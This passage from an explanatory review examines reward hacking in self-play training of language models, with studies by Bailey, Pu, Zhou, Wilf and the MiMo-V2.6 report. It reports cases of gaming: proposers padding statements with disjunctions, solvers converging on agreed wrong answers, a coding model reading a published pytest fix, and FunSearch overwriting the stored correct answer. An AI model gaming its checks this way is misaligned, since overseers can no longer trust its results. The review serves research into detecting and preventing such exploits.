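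After about four million attempts, the proposer began to write many more statements that the solver could sometimes prove, but they were of little use. More than 80% had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with under 10% of the original statements, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length. Proving any one alternative is enough to prove such a conclusion, so the difficulty probably came from the statements being long and messy rather than from the mathematics.

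The researchers prevented this by adding a guide, a third role that scored each new statement for clarity and for relevance to the unsolved one. They multiplied the proposer's reward by this score, and the new statements stayed about as long as the originals. The guide was a copy of the starting model that did not learn during self-play. The researchers had run a long trial, looked for flaws in the statements it produced, and instructed the guide to mark down statements with those flaws. The guide is therefore more like Ofria's repairs to his test for digital organisms than like an opponent.

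Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's progress to estimate what share of the original statements it would eventually prove. The estimates were 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. That gap is small, since the estimate can vary by 1.1% when the researchers leave out some of the data, but the version with the guide was ahead throughout training. Its estimated final rate was also 7% higher than that of a solver trained alone on the original statements. The full method eventually proved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that the lone solver never proved.

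The researchers also tested a frozen proposer. With it, the solver did better than it did alone, but worse than with a proposer that kept learning, even the one that gamed its reward. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the frozen proposer could write and had little left to practise on. This rare direct comparison supports the idea that a partner that adapts keeps supplying useful challenges. But the proposer needed some direction to be useful. One that was given neither the unsolved statements nor a guide wrote plenty of difficult problems, but they did not help the solver at all.

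The comparison measured proofs rather than exploits. A frozen proposer can't learn to game a reward, and a solver that trains alone has no proposer, so neither setup could have shown the same failure. A better test would train a proposer with the same reward against a frozen solver. If that proposer also came to propose long chains of alternatives, the flaw in the reward would be enough to explain the failure without a learning solver.

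### Filtering problems and checking answers

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate two safeguards, a filter on which problems enter training and a solver reward based on the correct answer. A single model with 4 billion parameters played both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote a short Python program with an input, and the solver predicted the output. The proposer's reward was defined as 1 − s, with no exception for problems that nobody solved.

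The filter admitted a program to training only if it ran and gave the same output twice. Without the filter, anything in the right format could enter. The solver earned reward either for matching the program's real output or for agreement, the share of 16 answers to the same question that were identical, so 16 identical wrong answers would earn full reward. The researchers also varied whether they calculated the proposer's reward from the real output or from the output the proposer had claimed.

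They repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language with 15 operations, in which every valid program returns exactly one whole number. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Filter | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| on | real output | real output | 71% | 61% |
| on | real output | agreement | 67% | 63% |
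| on | claimed output | agreement | 67% | 60% |
| off | real output | real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| off | claimed output | real output | 0.6% | 58% |
| off | real output | agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| off | claimed output | agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every run with the filter improved and every run without it collapsed. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Solvers rewarded for giving the real output failed because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output depended on accidents, such as the random order in which Python may store items. The reward then gave the solver little information.

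Pu and colleagues' conclusion that no reward they tried is enough without the filter is too strong for the tiny language, where solvers with a grounded reward stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%. Every valid program in that language has a single answer, so the language already rules out some of the problems the filter would remove. The improvements in that language are also uncertain. With 150 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a rise from 53% to 60% could be partly chance.

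The study has no run in which a solver trained alone, so it can't show whether a proposer made collapse more likely. The agreement reward would have the same flaw on a fixed list of questions, since 16 matching answers would still earn full reward. The proposer and solver also could hardly compete as hiders and seekers do, because one model played both roles and every update changed it.

Using the real output in the proposer's reward may still speed up the solver's collapse in one setting and limit the damage in another. In Python without the filter, solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed sooner with this kind of proposer. The researchers suggest that it wrote cleaner programs, so the answers came to agree more quickly. In the tiny language, however, the same combination ended with 38% accuracy, compared with 18% when the proposer's reward used its own claims.

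### Errors that convince a judge

Many tasks have no program that can check the answer, so developers use a language model as the judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a model judges its own work. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics problems and accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the correct one. Training then made it favour the kind of answer it had accepted. Averaged over three runs, two rounds of this raised the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems from 0.716 to 0.938, while true accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

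Accuracy was low because Zhou had deliberately suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning, to see what would happen when there were many wrong answers to accept. A little algebra explains why this matters. Let a be the model's true accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is then

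gap = (1 − a)f − am

The gap can never exceed 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy. When accuracy was about 0.2, the gap could be at most 0.8, and it reached 0.735. When the model could reason normally and started with an accuracy between 0.76 and 0.88, the gap was only 0.086 to 0.125. The largest possible gap is therefore smaller for a more capable model on the same problems, but it grows again if developers move on to harder ones.

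Despite the term "self-play", this experiment has no competition, because the judge was not rewarded for catching errors. It is therefore close to a single-agent baseline. Zhou also found that selecting programs by the judge's ratings, without any training, was enough to find its mistakes and produce a similar gap. A smaller model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and the judge picked the one it rated highest. With one program to choose from, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true rate by 0.20. With 16, the gap was 0.588, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

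A control run rewarded exact correct answers and kept the rest of the training the same. The gap barely changed and accuracy rose by 0.03, so the judge caused the failure, not the training method. The failure isn't inevitable, though. When Zhou repeated the self-judging experiment with Gemma, a model from another developer, the judge's pass rate rose significantly in only three of five runs.

Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. Zhou trained the model against a panel of three different judges, all of which had to accept an answer, and the share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41.2% to 73.3%. Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing worked much better. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain. This works only if the judge can solve the problem itself.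 When the small coding model had to write its own solution first, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637.

These results don't show whether a rival can discourage exploits, because no model had a reason to expose another's errors. Zhou points out that debate, in which a second model can expose an error, is a different mechanism.

### What a sound checker leaves open

One response to unreliable judges is to require a mathematical proof. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), the proposer writes a formal specification, which defines the permitted inputs and the conditions the output must satisfy. The solver writes a program in Rust, along with any proof steps the checker needs. The checker, Verus, then checks whether the program meets the specification for every permitted input.

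Ordinary tests try only some inputs. The researchers give the example of a program that should recognize prime numbers but whose only test expects "true" for 3, so a program that returns "true" only for 3 would pass. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a program that breaks the specification. A sound verifier may still reject correct programs because it can't complete their proofs, so the researchers trained the solver only on programs that passed and did not penalize the solver for the others.

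A model with 3 billion parameters learned much more when it trained on newly proposed specifications as well as a fixed set. It solved 25.25% of the problems in one unfamiliar test set on the first attempt, compared with 10.99% after training on the fixed set alone. On another test set, it solved 16.18%, compared with 10.99%. When the researchers removed the check and trained the solver on every program it wrote, the scores fell to 11.31% and 7.75%.

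The check was therefore important, but this comparison is between a sound checker and no checker, so it doesn't show how much formal proof adds to ordinary tests. The study also gives no count of exploits, and its proposer was not a rival. The proposer received no training reward that it could game. It saw 12 example problems labelled by difficulty and wrote new ones at four levels of difficulty.

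Even a perfect checker can accept a wrong program if the specification is incomplete. Wilf and colleagues illustrate this language with a program that finds the largest number in a list. Their specification requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list and to appear in the list. If the proposer left out the second requirement, the checker would correctly accept a program that returns 2,147,483,647, the largest value the number format can hold, for every list.

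A specification can also place no real requirement on a program. If it permits only input lists that are both longer than zero and exactly zero in length, no list qualifies, so every program satisfies it. The researchers filtered out malformed specifications, about half of the unique ones, but the filter did not check whether a specification matched anything a person might want. In this experiment, a useless specification probably only wasted practice. In a system that acted on its results, a person would need to check that the specification described the right goal.

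Formal verification, which Wilf and colleagues describe as a training signal that cannot be exploited, guarantees only the property being checked. Bailey and colleagues also used a proof checker, and their proposer still filled the training set with useless statements. The checker could confirm that the solver had proved a statement, but not that the statement was worth proving. The guarantee also assumes that the checking software works and that the agent can't tamper with it. Dharna and colleagues warn that a proof checker can become another part of the environment for an optimizer to exploit.

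### Attacking the environment before training

Developers can also use adversarial search to find loopholes before a model trains on them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, describes this approach for coding tasks in which a model must fix a bug in an existing project. The model could sometimes pass the tests by finding the published fix instead of working it out. In one early case, the model had to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, but it installed a later version in which the bug was already fixed and read that code.

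The team first deleted files that could reveal a solution, removed later changes from each project's history and restricted network access. It then used a "hack agent" to look for remaining loopholes. The agent started with examples of known exploits and found many others that the team had not seen in training. The team closed these and ran the agent again, which exposed further weaknesses. It repeated this until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

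The hack agent resembles the learning agents that game studios use to find bugs. It looks for flaws in the environment rather than competing with the model in training, and nothing in the report suggests that the two learned from each other. This setup may still have one benefit of competition, since each repair to the environment makes the hack agent look for a different loophole.

After the hack agent finally failed to find an exploit, the team kept auditing the model's attempts during training because a changing model might discover shortcuts that the agent had missed. A separate grading model set the reward to zero for attempts that it confirmed as exploits. The developer reports that these stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, but this figure includes only the exploits that the grader caught. Each training step used 1,568 problems with 16 attempts at each, so 2% of a full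 step would still be about 500 attempts. The team reports no run without the hack agent, so the figure does not show how much the agent helped.

### Creativity and control

Open-ended training is meant to keep producing new challenges and skills without a fixed final task. One reason for using it is that people can't write enough good problems. Bailey and colleagues write that in principle there is no limit to what self-play can learn. Wilf and colleagues hope that it will let models learn to reason in fields where examples of human reasoning are expensive to collect. They think this could make the technology less dependent on well-funded organizations.

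Dharna and colleagues also think that learning from reward can create new knowledge because it favours whatever works, including strategies no human has used before. They argue that the same process produces both discoveries and exploits. FunSearch, a 2023 Google DeepMind system, is a good example. It worked on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. A language model rewrote short programs for choosing the points, and an automatic evaluator scored the results.

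FunSearch found previously unknown sets. Its programs were readable, so the researchers noticed a symmetry in them and restricted the search to sets that had it. This raised the known minimum size of the largest possible set by more than any other result in 20 years. According to one of the researchers, the system also learned to cheat. For example, it found where the correct answer was stored in memory and changed it to something easier to match. FunSearch had no opponent in either case. Dharna and colleagues report that AI systems have since solved some important open problems on their own.

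The main safety concern is that designers never write down most of what they want. In 2022 researchers trained a controller to hold plasma in place with the magnetic coils of a fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable on the real machine for two seconds, which the physicists had doubted was possible. But it did so partly with coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. Any engineer would have known to avoid that strain without being told, but the controller's reward did not discourage it. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, so the team removed the controller's access to those coils and successfully retrained it.

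None of these researchers argue that open-ended training should stop. Dharna and colleagues want strong independent checks, such as replication, proof and expert review, and advise caution about giving automated systems full control. Zhou is more sceptical about one common method and considers improvements suspect if the only evidence for them comes from a judge that lacks the correct answers.

There is also evidence that strict checks can stop learning. In the Python experiment, the filter prevented collapse, but late in training fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems were suitable for the training set, and the solver stopped improving. At least in this experiment, the model could not keep producing useful challenges for itself. Pu and colleagues got no better results when they relaxed the filter, and they suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

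The results so far support the claim that models can learn a good deal from problems they write themselves, as long as people supply the direction and something reliable checks the answers. They fall well short of showing that self-play has no limits. The theorem-proving system learned for longer than earlier ones, but it relied on a proof checker, a list of target statements that did not come from the proposer, and a guide whose standards people had adjusted by hand. Its designers expect that harder problems will require a guide that learns too, and that guide's own training signal might also have flaws.

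### Precautions for training more capable agents

Training without an opponent still requires precautions, since FunSearch and Zhou's self-judging model both found exploits without one. When there is an opponent, there is more reason to repeat the checks, because each new strategy can change which exploits are worth using.

An audit that finds no exploits doesn't rule out many exploits during training. Suppose a hack agent makes 1,000 attempts on a set of environments and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of success, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 1,000 failed (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a training step with 25,088 attempts, as for *MiMo-V2.6*, would produce about 75 exploits. The model in training may also be better at finding exploits than the hack agent was.

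It therefore makes sense to repeat an audit whenever the agent's abilities change, not just after a set number of episodes. Some of the agents that Pan and colleagues trained changed their behaviour suddenly once their networks reached a certain size. The language-model agents in *AgentGarten* used ramps within 50 games, so a second audit after millions of episodes would come far too late. In the chess and impossible-test studies, some models cheated when they could not succeed honestly, which is a reason to also repeat an audit before moving an agent to harder problems.

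Developers also need to record exploits separately from success. In the Python experiment, Pu and colleagues let into training 5% of the programs that the filter should have rejected. The gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the Python test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. When they let in 40%, accuracy on that test fell to 0.004, but the average over a broader mix of tests was still slightly above its starting value, so developers tracking only that average would have missed the collapse.

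A single healthy run is also weak reassurance. In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then let in 5% of failed programs. By step 500, accuracy on the Python test was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run with a strict filter throughout. The same leak had done almost no harm when present from the start. Either the timing of the leak matters or runs vary a lot by chance, and developers would need several runs of each kind to tell which.

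Progress is hard to measure because some measures rise when an agent is gaming its reward. Bailey and colleagues' proposer wrote more solvable problems after it began to produce useless ones. In an experiment for *MiMo-V2.6*, models trained on test results without the extra grading increasingly wrote code that suppressed errors and relaxed checks, which can help a program pass tests while making it worse. To guard against this kind of problem, Zhou kept a set of correct answers that never appeared in any prompt or reward. This works well as long as developers rarely use the set to choose between models. If they keep whichever of many versions scores best on it, they are selecting for success on that measure, much as Zhou's judge selected from 16 programs.

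In competitive games, developers could record how often each side attempts a known exploit and how often the other side blocks it, because a win rate near 50% can hide an exploit that both sides use.

Finally, developers should test agents outside their training environment, as the drone researchers did with real aircraft. The Xiaomi team did something similar in software. It trained a model on coding tasks with four harnesses (the programs that give the model tools and pass on the results) and tested it with three others. The model's average score with the unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50% to 66% during training, so what it learned did not depend on a particular harness. But every harness used the same test problems, so a trick that exploited a flaw in them would have worked with all of the harnesses. A test can reveal an exploit only if it changes the part of the environment that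 the exploit depends on.

Some harmful strategies will pass even a test on the real system. The fusion controller worked on the actual reactor and would have counted as a success if scored on plasma stability. Physicists who knew the machine found the problem by looking at which coils the controller was using.
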